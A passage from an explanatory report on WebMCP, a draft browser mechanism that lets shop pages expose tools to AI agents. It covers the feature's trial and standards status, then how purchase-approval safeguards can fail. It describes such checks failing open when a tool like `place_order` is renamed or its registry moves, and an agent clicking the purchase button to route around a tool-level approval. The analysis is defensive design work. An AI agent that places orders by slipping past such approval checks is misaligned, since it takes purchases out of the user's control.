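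The feature is still experimental. Google's *Intent to Experiment* schedules a public trial for Chrome versions 149 to 156 and estimates a release in version 157. The draft specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, has editors from Microsoft and Google, but it is neither a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard nor on track to become one. According to W3C minutes (2026), the group had asked for design, privacy and security reviews, but the design reviewers had not responded by 20 August. Their entry for the proposal listed support from several stakeholders as missing. *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Edge browser offered the feature only if users turned on a setting, and that Firefox and Safari had not committed to it.

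WebMCP would not remove the need for upkeep. Tiwari notes that the place where pages register their tools moved during the trial from `navigator.modelContext` to `document.modelContext`. A safeguard that checked only the old place would miss tools registered in the new one. The DropTimes' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support* reports that WebMCP doesn't work in a browser running without a window, so checks would also need an open browser tab. The agent could also click the purchase button instead of calling the tool if the button stays on the page and the safeguard doesn't block such clicks.

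A shop can rename a tool as easily as a button. If `place_order` became `checkout`, an approval rule for the old name would fail open, just like the rule for `#place-order`. But blocking every unlisted tool would be much easier than blocking every unlisted element. Pages in the data Zhang and colleagues used have about 1,135 elements on average, while a shop might need only a dozen tools, few enough for a person to read the whole list each time it changed.
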